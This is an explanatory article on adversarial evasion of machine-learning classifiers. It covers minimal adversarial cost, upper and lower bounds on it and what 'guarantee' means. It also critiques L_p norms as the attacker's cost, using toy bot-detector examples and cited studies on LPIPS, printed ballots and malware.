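# Adversarial example attacks without cost guarantees, and the use of L_p norms as the attacker's cost

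## The least cost of evading a classifier, and what a guarantee on it means

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or legitimate for email, or bot or human for accounts. Machine-learning classifiers usually reduce an input to a list of numbers, called features, and compute a score from them. When there are two labels, the classifier chooses between them by whether the score is above a threshold. An evasion attack changes an input at test time, after training, so that the classifier mislabels it. The changed input is called an adversarial example.

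An attacker who is free to change everything will usually evade the classifier, but the changes may defeat the purpose of the attack. A spammer who replaces the sales pitch with a weather report, for example, sells nothing. The least cost of evasion is therefore a better measure of a classifier's resistance than whether evasion is possible. Most attacks give only the cost of the adversarial example they happened to find, which may be higher than the least cost.

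The idea of evasion as cost minimisation comes from spam filtering. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) assigned a cost to changing each feature of a message and a gain to getting the message delivered. Their attacker looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that pushes the filter's score past its threshold, and makes those changes only if they cost less than the gain. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) considered an attacker who does not know the filter and can only test messages against it. They called the lowest cost the minimal adversarial cost. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) brought the idea to neural networks by posing the problem of finding the closest image that a network assigns to a chosen wrong label. Finding that image exactly is hard in general, so the paper used an approximation.

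### Defining the minimum

A cost function C(x, x') gives the attacker's cost of changing the original input x into x'. This cost may be measured in money, hours of work or number of edits. Very often it is an L_p distance between the feature lists of the two inputs. L_1 is the sum of the sizes of the individual changes, L_2 is the straight-line distance, and L_infinity is the size of the largest single change.

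Not every list of numbers describes something that can exist. A malware file with altered bytes may no longer run, and no account has posted two and a half replies. A valid input is one that could occur in the domain and still serves the attacker's purpose. With these pieces in place, the minimal adversarial cost for x is

c* = the minimum of C(x, x') over all valid x' that evade the classifier.

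If no valid input evades, c* is infinite by convention.

This quantity has several names. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) calls it the minimum adversarial distortion, and *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) calls it the decision boundary distance. Both use an L_p distance as the cost. *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) allows other costs and takes the minimum only over inputs that the attacker can reach from x by permitted changes. Two papers can therefore report different minimums for the same classifier and input, and both can be correct.

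c* also depends on what counts as evasion. Kulynych and colleagues let the attacker aim either to cross the threshold or to reach a stated level of confidence in the wrong label. The stricter aim can raise c* but not lower it, since fewer inputs satisfy that aim.

c* also belongs to a single input. A figure for a whole classifier has to summarise many of them, by a mean or a median, or by the robustness–perturbation curve that Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, recommend. That curve plots, for each budget (the largest cost the attacker may spend, often written epsilon), the fraction of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly.

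### A small bot detector

Kulynych and colleagues illustrate their method with a toy Twitter-bot detector that looks at two features of an account. A similar one is small enough to solve by hand. Let a and b count two kinds of added activity, say replies and likes, both starting at 0. The detector computes the score

f(a, b) = 5 - 2a - b

and flags the account as a bot when the score is above 0. The untouched account scores 5. Its operator escapes the flag as soon as 2a + b reaches 5.

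Suppose for now that a and b can take any real value. The boundary between flagged and unflagged accounts is the line 2a + b = 5, and c* is the distance from the starting point to that line under the L_p norm used as the cost.

The distance has a closed form for any linear score f(x) = w · x + t, where w is the list of weights and t a constant. A change δ alters the score by w · δ. Hölder's inequality limits how large that can be:

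|w · δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q × ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

To bring the score from f(x) to 0, the attacker needs |w · δ| to be at least |f(x)|, so the change δ must have L_p size at least |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q, where ‖w‖_q is the dual norm of the weights. Some change always attains this bound, so it is the exact distance. L_1 and L_infinity are each other's duals, and L_2 is its own. For the detector, with f = 5 and weights of size 2 and 1, the distance is 5/2 = 2.5 in L_1, 5/√5 ≈ 2.24 in L_2, and 5/3 ≈ 1.67 in L_infinity.

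| Cost function | Dual norm of the weights | Distance to the boundary | Cheapest change (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_1 | largest weight = 2 | 5 / 2 = 2.5 | (2.5, 0) |
| L_2 | √(4 + 1) ≈ 2.24 | 5 / √5 ≈ 2.24 | (2, 1) |
| L_infinity | sum of weights = 3 | 5 / 3 ≈ 1.67 | (1.67, 1.67) |

Under L_1, the operator raises only a, because each unit of a lowers the score by two points and each unit of b lowers it by one. Under L_infinity, only the larger change counts, so the operator also raises b by the same amount as a, which doesn't increase the norm.

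The same reasoning applies when features have different unit costs. Lowd and Meek consider a cost that multiplies the size of each feature's change by its unit cost and adds the results. They observe that against a linear classifier with continuous features, the attacker need only change the feature with the highest ratio of weight to unit cost. If a cost 3 per unit and b cost 1, the ratios would be 2/3 and 1, so the attacker would leave a unchanged and change b by five units.

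With more than two labels, a separate boundary divides the predicted label from each of the others. For a classifier with linear scores, *DeepFool* (2015) finds the smallest L_2 change by projecting the input onto the nearest of these boundaries. Neural networks generally have curved boundaries, so the formula doesn't apply to them.

Now suppose a and b must again be whole numbers, and each one-unit step in either costs 1. Two steps lower the score by at most 4, so the account stays flagged. Three steps are enough because (3, 0) brings the score to -1 and (2, 1) brings it to 0, and only scores above 0 are flagged. So c* = 3.

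The L_1 minimum of 2.5 assumes that an account can make fractional changes, such as posting half a reply. It is still a lower bound for real accounts, because every whole-number change is also a real-valued change. Since real accounts can only change in whole steps, evasion must take at least 3. Rounding up happens to give the exact minimum here, but it would not if the operator could add only one unit of a, because the smallest evasion would then be (1, 3), which takes four steps.

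Dalvi and colleagues faced the same kind of problem with many more features. In their integer program, each possible change has a cost and lowers the score by a known amount, and the attacker must bring the score down to the threshold at the least total cost. This problem is NP-hard (no known method solves every large case in reasonable time), even though the score is a plain sum. They rounded the score contributions to a grid and applied dynamic programming, which can approximate the minimum cost to any precision, given enough computation.

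### Bounds from above and below

Suppose that an attack on the whole-number detector returns (1, 3), which has a score of 0 and a cost of four steps. Running the detector once confirms that the account passes, which proves that c* is at most 4. It does not prove that c* is exactly 4, and in this case c* is lower.

The cost of any valid adversarial example is an upper bound on c*. Scionis and colleagues state the same inequality for all attacks that search for the smallest L_p change, and they point out that the attack collections now standard for testing image classifiers come with no evidence of optimality. Running several attacks and keeping the lowest-cost result for each input can tighten the bound. However many attacks the evaluator adds, the result remains only an upper bound unless someone proves that no adversarial example has a lower cost.

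That proof would be a lower bound, a cost below which no valid input evades. It needs a different kind of evidence because it covers every input in a region, not a single one. For the detector, a change of L_1 size less than 2.5 lowers the score by less than 5, so the input is still flagged. Weng and colleagues prove a general version. For each rival label, they divide the correct label's lead in score by the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink as the input changes (its Lipschitz constant). The smallest quotient is a lower bound on c* in the chosen L_p distance. For a linear score, the rate equals the dual norm of the weights, and the bound reduces to the closed form. For a deep network, the rate is hard to compute, and the easy way to bound it, multiplying together a rate for each layer, often gives a very loose result.

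Marro and Lombardi study the computational complexity of attacking and verifying ReLU classifiers, which are networks built from sums, multiplication by constants and the function max(x, 0). For these networks, deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given L_p distance is NP-complete, and proving that none exists is coNP-complete. These are worst-case results, and particular networks may be easier. An adversarial example is quick to check once found, but complexity theorists do not expect its absence to have a short proof in general.

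When a lower bound takes too much computation to prove, it can be estimated instead. Weng and colleagues did this with a score called CLEVER, which samples the slope of the network at random points near the input and infers the steepest slope statistically. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, replied that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function, which rounds each input to one of a set of levels, in front of an ordinary, fragile network. The slope is then zero at almost every point, so the sampled slopes are almost all zero and the network's CLEVER score is high, as if it were very robust. CLEVER is meant only for functions without jumps, so Goodfellow also replaced the jumps with very steep ramps, which random samples almost never hit. If the bot detector rounded a and b down to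 whole numbers before scoring them, its slope would also be zero almost everywhere, yet an attacker could evade it in three steps.

When the upper and lower bounds are both valid, the least cost lies between them, and an evaluator can work on narrowing the gap. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) start with a lower bound of zero and use the distance of an adversarial example found by an ordinary attack as the upper bound. A verification program then determines whether any adversarial example exists within a chosen distance between the two. If one does, its distance becomes the new upper bound; if none does, the tested distance becomes the new lower bound. They repeat this until the bounds differ by less than 0.001. For the whole-number detector, if an attack finds a four-step change and a proof rules out anything below 2.5, the least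 cost must be 3 or 4, and testing the three-step changes determines which.

Whether an evaluator needs an upper or a lower bound on c* depends on who will rely on it. A defender needs a lower bound, because mistaking an upper bound for c* makes the classifier seem stronger than it is, while a loose lower bound only makes it seem weaker. An upper bound is useful to people who evade a classifier to protect themselves. Kulynych and colleagues also apply their method for web users who want to defeat a classifier that infers which sites they visit. For these users, an upper bound shows that protection is available at that cost or less.

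### Five claims under one word

Authors use "guarantee" for claims of very different strength. In the table, C is the cost of the adversarial example the attack returned.

| Claim | What follows for c* |
|---|---|
| The attack succeeded | c* ≤ C |
| The cost is minimal | c* = C |
| The cost is within a factor k of minimal | C / k ≤ c* ≤ C |
| No valid input costing less than L evades | c* ≥ L |
| The attack succeeds with probability at least p | no lower bound |

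An attack's success is the easiest claim to establish, since a valid input that evades the classifier proves it. Marro and Lombardi call an attack exact if it solves the minimisation to optimality or, when the task is only to find an adversarial example within a budget, if it succeeds whenever one exists. Every other attack is heuristic, and its failure to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists.

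Only an exact attack can prove that an adversarial example has the least possible cost, and the proof holds only for the cost function and the set of valid inputs it uses. The minimum may also be proven only to within a tolerance, such as the 0.001 used by Carlini and colleagues.

Lowd and Meek introduced the guarantee within a factor for cases where the true minimum cost can't practically be found. The factor also gives a lower bound on that minimum. If an attack with a proven factor of 2 returns an evasion costing four steps, no evasion costs less than two. Such a bound requires a known numerical factor. Convolutional networks are common in image recognition, and for random ones, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that a single gradient step can find an adversarial example at an L_2 distance of order ‖x‖/√d, where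 x is the input and d is its number of dimensions. This distance is essentially the smallest possible. But "of order" leaves a constant unspecified, and the theorem concerns random networks, so it doesn't give a cost for any particular trained model.

A proof that no evasion costs less than L may not include an adversarial example, and it can be correct but nearly useless if L is far below the least cost, c*. For example, it is true that no evasion of the bot detector costs less than one step, but c* is three steps.

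Guarantees on the probability of evasion are meant to help the attacker. *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (2023) constructs a distribution of modified inputs and proves a lower bound on the probability that a random draw from it fools the target model, which the attacker can only query. If this bound is above zero, some input in the distribution evades the model, and if that input is valid, its cost is an upper bound on c*. But even when the success probability is 90 or 100 per cent, an input outside the distribution might evade the model at a much lower cost.

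## Using an L_p distance as the attacker's cost

For images, the usual cost function is an L_p distance between the pixel values of the original and changed images. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured attacks this way. Such a distance is quick to compute and makes results easy to compare, but these advantages don't show that it reflects the attacker's actual cost.

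### Four distances

Write δ for the change x' - x and n for the number of features. For p of 1 or more,

‖δ‖_p = (|δ_1|^p + |δ_2|^p + ... + |δ_n|^p)^(1/p).

Setting p to 1 or 2 gives L_1 or L_2. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and the limit, L_infinity, is the size of that change. L_0 is the number of features that differ. It isn't strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count the same, but researchers group it with the L_p norms.

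| Distance | What it measures | The attacker it describes |
|---|---|---|
| L_0 | number of features changed | pays for each feature touched, however large the change |
| L_1 | sum of the changes | pays by the unit, at one rate for all features |
| L_2 | straight-line distance | pays more for one large change than for many small ones with the same sum |
| L_infinity | largest single change | changes every feature for the price of one |

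Under L_1, the whole-number bot detector has two lowest-cost evasions, (3, 0) and (2, 1), each taking three steps. Under L_0, (3, 0) has the lower cost because it changes only one feature. Under L_2 and L_infinity, (2, 1) has the lower cost because its L_2 length is 2.24 and its largest change is 2, compared with 3 on both measures for (3, 0).

Real attackers fit these descriptions loosely. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can change a small part of the picture by as much as they like, which is close to an L_0 cost. L_infinity suits someone who can add a faint pattern to an entire image file. L_1 suits a bot operator who pays the same amount for every reply. It is harder to name an attacker whose cost matches L_2, which is appealing mostly for mathematical reasons.

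The choice of distance matters more as the number of features grows. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten categories, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 8/255 in every value has

- L_infinity size 8/255 ≈ 0.031
- L_2 length 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74
- L_1 size 8/255 × 3,072 ≈ 96
- L_0 size 3,072, the largest possible.

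L_2 is never smaller than L_infinity and never larger than √n times L_infinity, and L_1 stands in the same relation to L_2. These limits are so far apart that a guarantee in one distance implies little about another. Suppose someone proves that no change of up to 8/255 (about 0.031) per value evades a classifier. The proof also covers every change with an L_2 length up to 0.031, but not all longer ones, because an attacker could put the whole length into a single value. An L_2 budget of 1 lets the attacker move one colour value from 0 to 1, which the L_infinity budget forbids, or move every value by about 4.6/255, which is less than the 8/255 that the L_infinity budget allows.

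An adversarial example is easier to convert because the evaluator can measure it in all four distances. Each measurement is an upper bound on c* under that distance, though probably a loose one for the distances the attack did not try to reduce.

Papers differ in the pixel scale they use and in how they define L_0, which can cause confusion. An L_2 length of 1.74 on pixel values from 0 to 1 becomes about 443 on values from 0 to 255. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes L_0 as the number of altered pixels, while Sen and colleagues count each colour value separately. Changing all three colour values of one pixel therefore gives an L_0 distance of 1 under the first definition and 3 under the second.

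### The case for L_p budgets

An attack on a neural network usually takes many small steps and has to keep the image within the budget throughout. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack of this type, follows the slope of the classifier's error and then projects the image onto the nearest point within the budget. For L_infinity, the best step moves every value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the slope, and the projection trims any value that has moved more than epsilon. For L_2, the step follows the slope itself, and the projection scales the whole change down to length epsilon if it is longer. Both take a line or two of code. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) point out in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* that speed also matters, because search methods evaluate the distance many times.

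L_p distances also make proofs easier. The closed form for linear classifiers follows from Hölder's inequality, and Weng and colleagues' lower bound extends the same reasoning to neural networks.

A shared budget lets researchers compare classifiers from different groups and measure progress. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) describes an L_infinity budget of 8/255 as well established for CIFAR-10. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) tested classifiers at 8/255 in L_infinity and at 1 in L_2. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L_infinity attacks from barely above 70 per cent to 74 per cent. It put the best accuracy on unaltered images at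 about 100 per cent.

L_p budgets make most sense as a minimum standard. An attacker limited to 8/255 can change each colour value by at most about 3 per cent of its range, and real attackers often have more freedom than that. A classifier that this attacker can fool is not robust, however difficult other attacks would be. This holds only if the changed image still shows the same thing as the original, which is not always true. Withstanding this attacker is much weaker evidence about robustness, because attackers with more freedom may still succeed.

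Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, says that norms are "convenient to implement and to study mathematically". He prefers L_infinity because images near a labelled image are more likely to share its label when distance is measured that way. In his example from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on a 28 by 28 grid of grey pixels, an image of a 7 and an image of a 9 are only 3.21 apart in L_2. Changing each of the 784 pixels by about 0.11 gives the same L_2 distance but would look like faint noise. An L_2 budget that allows this noise therefore also allows the 7 to become a 9. In L_infinity, the two digits are 0.996 apart, almost the maximum of 1. The example compares real digits, so it doesn't rule out an artificial image that changes the label within a smaller budget. Goodfellow also notes that L_0 and L_1 do better in other examples.

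Another justification for L_infinity is that cameras and image files store brightness in discrete levels, so a small enough change disappears in rounding. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) attributes this argument to earlier work and calls the norm "a reasonable but arbitrary choice", since people also respond to how many pixels change. The argument supports a budget of around one level, or 1/255, but the usual CIFAR-10 budget is eight levels.

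Many papers use an L_p norm without arguing for it. Sen and colleagues report that, of the 27 papers in their survey that used pixel norms, 20 per cent assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception well, half used a norm because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

### Distance and visible change

An L_p distance does not measure visible change, because images that look alike can be far apart under it and images that look different can be close together.

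A small rotation or shift hardly alters how a picture looks, but it changes nearly every pixel. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured the changes in two 32 by 32 images that earlier researchers had rotated and shifted until a network mistook a dog for a cat and a horse for a truck. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each image had changed, at least one of them by 0.87 or more. The L_2 distances were 15.83 or more, about nine times the largest distance possible when no value changes by more than 8/255. A search within a normal L_p budget would never find these images.

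Defences built around an L_p budget can also fail against other types of change. Laidlaw and colleagues tested classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained against L_infinity attacks kept 49.0 per cent accuracy under those attacks, but only 4.8 per cent under an attack that slightly displaces pixels. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) argues more generally that no single, easily defined type of change is likely to cover what a deployed model will face. Someone measuring c* could therefore find a high minimum in L_infinity even when an attacker can evade the classifier by other means at very low cost.

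Images can also be close in L_p and look different. Sharif and colleagues tested this with 399 people in the United States, each of whom labelled 25 images by choosing from ten categories. One group saw original images, another saw adversarial examples made to fool only a neural network, and a third saw images with changes of similar L_p size, made to mislead people as well as the network. For L_0, a team member made the third group's images by editing digits by hand. For L_2 and L_infinity, a program searched for changes that fooled the network while lowering the image's structural similarity score, which compares its brightness, contrast and local structure with those of the original.

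| Distance and dataset | Size of change | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy when made to fool the network | Accuracy when made to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_0, MNIST | 4 to 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L_2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L_infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The most striking result is for L_0, where changing one pixel in twenty left people's accuracy intact or destroyed it, depending on which pixels changed. People rated their confidence in their wrong answers at 4.19 out of 5 on average.

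The other two results are less relevant to current benchmarks because the changes were larger. An L_infinity size of 0.1 is about three times 8/255, and an L_2 length of 6 is more than three times the largest possible under an L_infinity limit of 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller changes might not mislead people. They also measured whether people mislabelled an image, not whether people noticed the alteration.

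Sen and colleagues directly measured when people notice a change to an image. Participants looked at a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a change step by step until they could just see a difference. The analysis kept the 42 of 68 participants who passed the attention checks. If an L_p distance measured visibility, all the barely noticeable versions of a photograph would be the same distance from the original. For the panda, the median L_1 distance (on the 0 to 255 scale) was 8,928 when the change affected 96 scattered pixels and 1,068,581, about 120 times as large, when it followed the direction of an adversarial attack.

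Choosing a different p cannot fix this. The researchers changed 288 red values in the cat photograph by the same amount a, choosing values either at random across the picture or around the cat's eyes. For any fixed p, the L_p distance is a × 288^(1/p) in both cases, so if that distance measured how noticeable a change is, both changes would become noticeable at the same a. The median participant noticed the scattered changes at a = 62 and the changes around the eyes at a = 37.

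Of the measures tested, the L_3 distance varied least across the images with barely noticeable changes, though it still varied considerably. The study used only three photographs, and participants saw the original first, an advantage that a person checking real inputs may not have. These limits would matter more if the aim were to find the right measure of visibility, but one clear counterexample is enough to reject L_p distances.

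### Changes of label within the budget

Suppose a few added strokes turn a handwritten 3 into an 8 while keeping the L_p distance from the original image below epsilon. A standard evaluation still uses the original label, so it counts the correct output, 8, as an error and the incorrect output, 3, as robust.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues define an invariance-based adversarial example as an image altered so that its true label changes but the classifier's answer does not. In the more familiar sensitivity-based kind, the classifier's answer changes even though the true label stays the same. They show that defences against sensitivity-based attacks make classifiers worse on invariance-based ones. They also attacked classifiers with proven robustness, making small changes that led human labellers to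 assign an image a different class but provably left the classifier's answer unchanged. The proofs were correct, but they guaranteed an unchanged answer on images where the answer should have changed.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate how much this affects the CIFAR-10 benchmark. They showed people images that AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, had produced to fool their best classifier. They estimate that human accuracy under these attacks would level off near 90 per cent, and they attribute the shortfall to invalid images, which no longer match their original labels. They project that classifier accuracy will also level off at about 90 per cent as models and datasets grow. If the human estimate is right, a classifier that scores 74 per cent is about 16 points below human performance. The human evaluation was small, so the exact ceiling is uncertain.

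Label changes also weaken the upper bounds from the previous section. The cost of an adversarial example is an upper bound on c* only if the example is valid. If the attacker needs an image of a 3 to be misclassified, a change that turns it into an image of an 8 is not a valid evasion. An attack that searches for the smallest L_p change doesn't check for this, so someone has to inspect its output, or at least a sample of it.

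### A learned distance

One response is to replace L_p with a distance that agrees better with human judgement. The best-known candidate is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). To compute it, one feeds both images through a neural network that already classifies photographs and records the activations, the numbers that each layer passes on. At every position in a layer, one rescales the list of activations to length 1, and then divides by the square root of the layer's width times its height so that large layers do not dominate. Joining the results from all layers into one long list φ(x) gives

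LPIPS(x, x') = ‖φ(x) - φ(x')‖_2.

This is still an L_2 distance, but between the network's activations for the images rather than between their pixels. The original version also weights the activations to fit human similarity judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues used the unweighted version.

They tested it on about 2,800 pairs of images, each a photograph and an adversarial example made from it. The examples came from seven kinds of attack, including L_2, L_infinity, recolouring and displacement of pixels, each at three strengths. Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and the other image for a second, and then said whether the two were the same. The researchers also included pairs of identical images as a check, and participants called only 4.1 per cent of these different. When LPIPS used AlexNet, an early image classifier, the average LPIPS distance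 of an attack's images had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. Even an untrained network gave a better correlation than pixel L_2.

The correlation uses averages over many images, so it does not show that LPIPS predicts visibility for a single pair. Sen and colleagues had also tried a distance based on a neural network, and it did badly. For barely noticeable changes to the macaw, the median distance was 1.8 with scattered dots and 13.6 along an adversarial direction. But they used only the last hidden layer of the network that the adversarial directions were designed to fool, so a large shift there is unsurprising.

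Laidlaw and colleagues also used LPIPS as the budget for adversarial training. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, they counted an image as correctly classified only if the classifier withstood all five attacks not based on LPIPS. Training with LPIPS gave 32.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 12.3 per cent for L_2 and 0.5 per cent for L_infinity. The LPIPS-trained classifier had not trained on any of those five attacks, so this is good evidence that an LPIPS budget covers a wider range of changes. But their strongest attack within an LPIPS budget reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 2.4 per cent.

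LPIPS lacks much of the convenience of L_p. Choosing the best step requires approximately solving a system of equations, and the projection is also approximate because the allowed region is irregular in shape. Proving that no adversarial example exists within an LPIPS budget would require analyzing the network that defines the distance as well as the classifier.

The network that defines the distance is also open to attack. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, took 12,227 reference images, each with two distorted versions, for which all the people asked had agreed on which version was closer to the reference. They made an imperceptible change to the closer version and checked whether a similarity measure now ranked it as the more distant one. Ordinary attacks from image classification fooled every measure they tested, including LPIPS. Changes designed against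 LPIPS also fooled other measures.

In these attacks, LPIPS overstated a change that people could not see. An evaluation with an LPIPS budget may therefore exclude invisible changes that a real attacker could use, and a minimum cost in LPIPS may overstate how visible the change is. Older measures have similar faults. Sharif and colleagues found a structural similarity of only 0.36 (where 1 means identical) between the horse and its transformed copy, but 0.89 between pictures of two different animals. They recommend that researchers test similarity on people as well as with known measures.

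Salamati and colleagues use human judgments to guide the attack. A search program generates a batch of altered images, a person picks those most like the original, and the program builds the next batch around the chosen ones. In their experiments, about ten such choices were enough to produce an adversarial example. They also found adversarial examples that looked the same as the original against networks trained to resist L_infinity attacks. People can do this reliably because they only have to rank the images. But because the method collects only rankings, it produces no cost figure to compare between classifiers.

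### Attackers who need not hide

Even a perfect measure of visibility would be the right cost function only for an attacker whose main problem is being seen. Borji (2022) argues in the opinion piece *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* that attackers often don't have this problem. Someone who alters a traffic sign to mislead a self-driving car may be able to do it when nobody is watching. A face-verification system that handles millions of images has no person checking each one, because it was built to avoid that work. In such settings, he sees no point in assuming that the change must be imperceptible.

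Invisibility does have value to the attacker when a person inspects the input and can act on what they see. Sharif and colleagues observe that airport staff can stop a traveller in an obvious disguise whatever the face-recognition system reports. Even then, invisibility is often a condition the attack must meet rather than a cost that grows with the size of the change. Once a change is faint enough to pass the inspector, making it half as strong may not benefit the attacker.

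A sticker that covers 5 by 5 pixels of a 32 by 32 color image can change 75 values by as much as 1, which gives an L_infinity size of up to 1 and an L_2 length of up to 8.7. Under either norm, the sticker can have a far higher cost than changing every value by 8/255. But the sticker is easier for someone standing in front of the camera, who can print and attach it in minutes, whereas precise control of all 3,072 values would probably require access to the image file. Setting a cost in money, time or effort requires knowledge of the domain, especially where arbitrary changes would break the input.

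### Norm-based attacks on printed ballots

Attackers who alter physical objects face a further difficulty, because their changes pass through printers and cameras before reaching the classifier. Kamal and colleagues studied this with machine-learning models that decide whether a voter has filled in the bubble next to a candidate's name. Their attacker controls a ballot printer and adds faint noise to the bubbles. In their election model, the attacker's cost is the number of altered ballots, which depends on the candidates' support, the number of votes cast and the certainty the attacker wants. The L_p distance is not part of this cost and only limits how visible the noise may be.

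To compare norms fairly, Kamal and colleagues set a separate budget for each one by showing printed examples to six election-security experts and letting the majority decide which noise levels were imperceptible. The resulting budgets were 16/255 for L_infinity, 20 for L_1, 2 for L_2 and a single pixel for the basic L_0 attack. They then attacked 1,000 bubble images, half blank and half filled, and tested four models on the digital files and on printed and scanned copies. The models were a linear classifier (SVM), two convolutional networks (VGG-16 and ResNet-20) and a more recent transformer network (CaiT).

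| Model | Unaltered bubbles, printed | L_infinity, digital → printed | L_1, digital → printed | L_2, digital → printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 97.7% | 50.0% → 58.3% | 50.0% → 60.3% | 50.0% → 55.2% |
| VGG-16 | 97.2% | 0.0% → 100% | 50.0% → 70.8% | 0.0% → 94.6% |
| ResNet-20 | 97.6% | 0.0% → 100% | 0.0% → 97.1% | 0.0% → 98.9% |
| CaiT | 99.4% | 50.0% → 54.0% | 49.9% → 50.1% | 49.8% → 50.3% |

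The figures are the models' accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. On the digital files, the L_2 attack was the strongest or tied for strongest against every model. After printing, L_1 was strongest against three of the four models and L_2 was strongest against the SVM. Kamal and colleagues conclude that the digital ranking does not hold after printing and that evaluations of ballot classifiers need physical tests.

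Printing changed the strength of the attacks more consistently than their order, which clearly reversed only for VGG-16. The L_infinity and L_2 attacks fooled that model on every digital image but on few or none of the printed ones, while the weaker L_1 attack kept much of its effect. On CaiT, L_1 and L_2 differed by two images in a thousand after printing. On ResNet-20, none of the printed attacks had much effect, and the strongest, L_1, lowered accuracy to half a point below that on unaltered bubbles.

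An accuracy of 50 per cent can also be misleading. The researchers report that models with this accuracy often mislabelled every blank bubble and labelled every filled one correctly. An attacker who only wants blank bubbles to count as votes would then have succeeded completely, although it looks as if half the attacks failed.

The team also compared the noise before and after printing, and found that the attacks that survived were not the ones the printer had reproduced most faithfully. The printer reproduced the single-pixel L_0 noise best by two of the three measures used, root-mean-square error and structural similarity, but no model mislabelled any of the printed images with that noise.

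## Setting costs for inputs that must stay valid

Almost any small change to the pixels of a photograph produces another photograph, but small changes to malware files, payments, social-media accounts and phishing websites are more likely to make them invalid. An L_p ball (the set of all inputs within a given L_p distance of the original) therefore poorly describes what an attacker can do with these inputs.

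Most points in the L_p ball around an input are not valid inputs. For example, a fraud detector may store the device used for a payment as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the device. The ball around a payment from an Android phone then includes points where the device is half Android and half iPhone. An evaluator who lets the attacker use such points will underestimate the attacker's minimum cost. In their Twitter-bot study, Kulynych and colleagues found that the minimum cost of a valid evasion was up to 26 times the L_1 distance to the classifier's boundary.

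Changing one feature can also change another. An account's average number of likes per post falls when it posts something that nobody likes, so a bot operator who adds posts must also buy likes to keep the average from falling. Many features can change in only one direction, whereas an L_p ball allows equal changes in both. An account can't get younger, and malware authors can usually add code safely, but removing code may disable the malware.

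Changes that a norm counts as equal can also cost an attacker very different amounts. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, estimate that a fraudster pays $0.10 to change the type of device a payment seems to come from and about $20 to change the type of payment card, though L_0 counts each as one changed feature. They add that imperceptibility means little for such data, since nobody can say whether a payment of $201 looks different from one of $200.

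### Changing the features and changing the object

An attacker submits a file or a payment, and the defender's software computes features from it. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call the set of real objects the problem space and the set of feature lists the feature space. The step from object to features usually has no inverse, so an attacker may know which features would evade the detector but not how to build an object that has them, or whether one exists.

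Building the object also tends to change features that the attacker did not mean to change. To add a system call to an Android app, for example, the attacker must supply valid parameters and import the code that the call depends on, which may alter other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. If the attacker wants to change the features x by δ, the finished object has the features x + δ + η, where η represents the side effects. The side effects can move the score in either direction, and the attacker usually can't calculate them exactly in advance.

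They ask anyone who designs an attack of this kind to state four things:

- which changes the attacker can make, such as adding code but not removing it
- what the changed object must still do. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so in practice this means a set of tests
- how genuine the object must look to a person who examines it
- which automatic processing the change must survive, such as a tool that strips unused code from programs (or, for the ballots, a printer and a scanner).

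Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that an evading object can exist only if some permitted change to the features evades. They prove the converse for cases where the attacker can produce every permitted feature change in a real object. This is close to true of image files, where an attacker can set each pixel separately. A proof that no permitted feature change evades therefore applies to real objects too, provided that the permitted changes include every change an attacker can produce in a real object. But an evading list of features doesn't give an upper bound on c* until someone builds an object that has those features.

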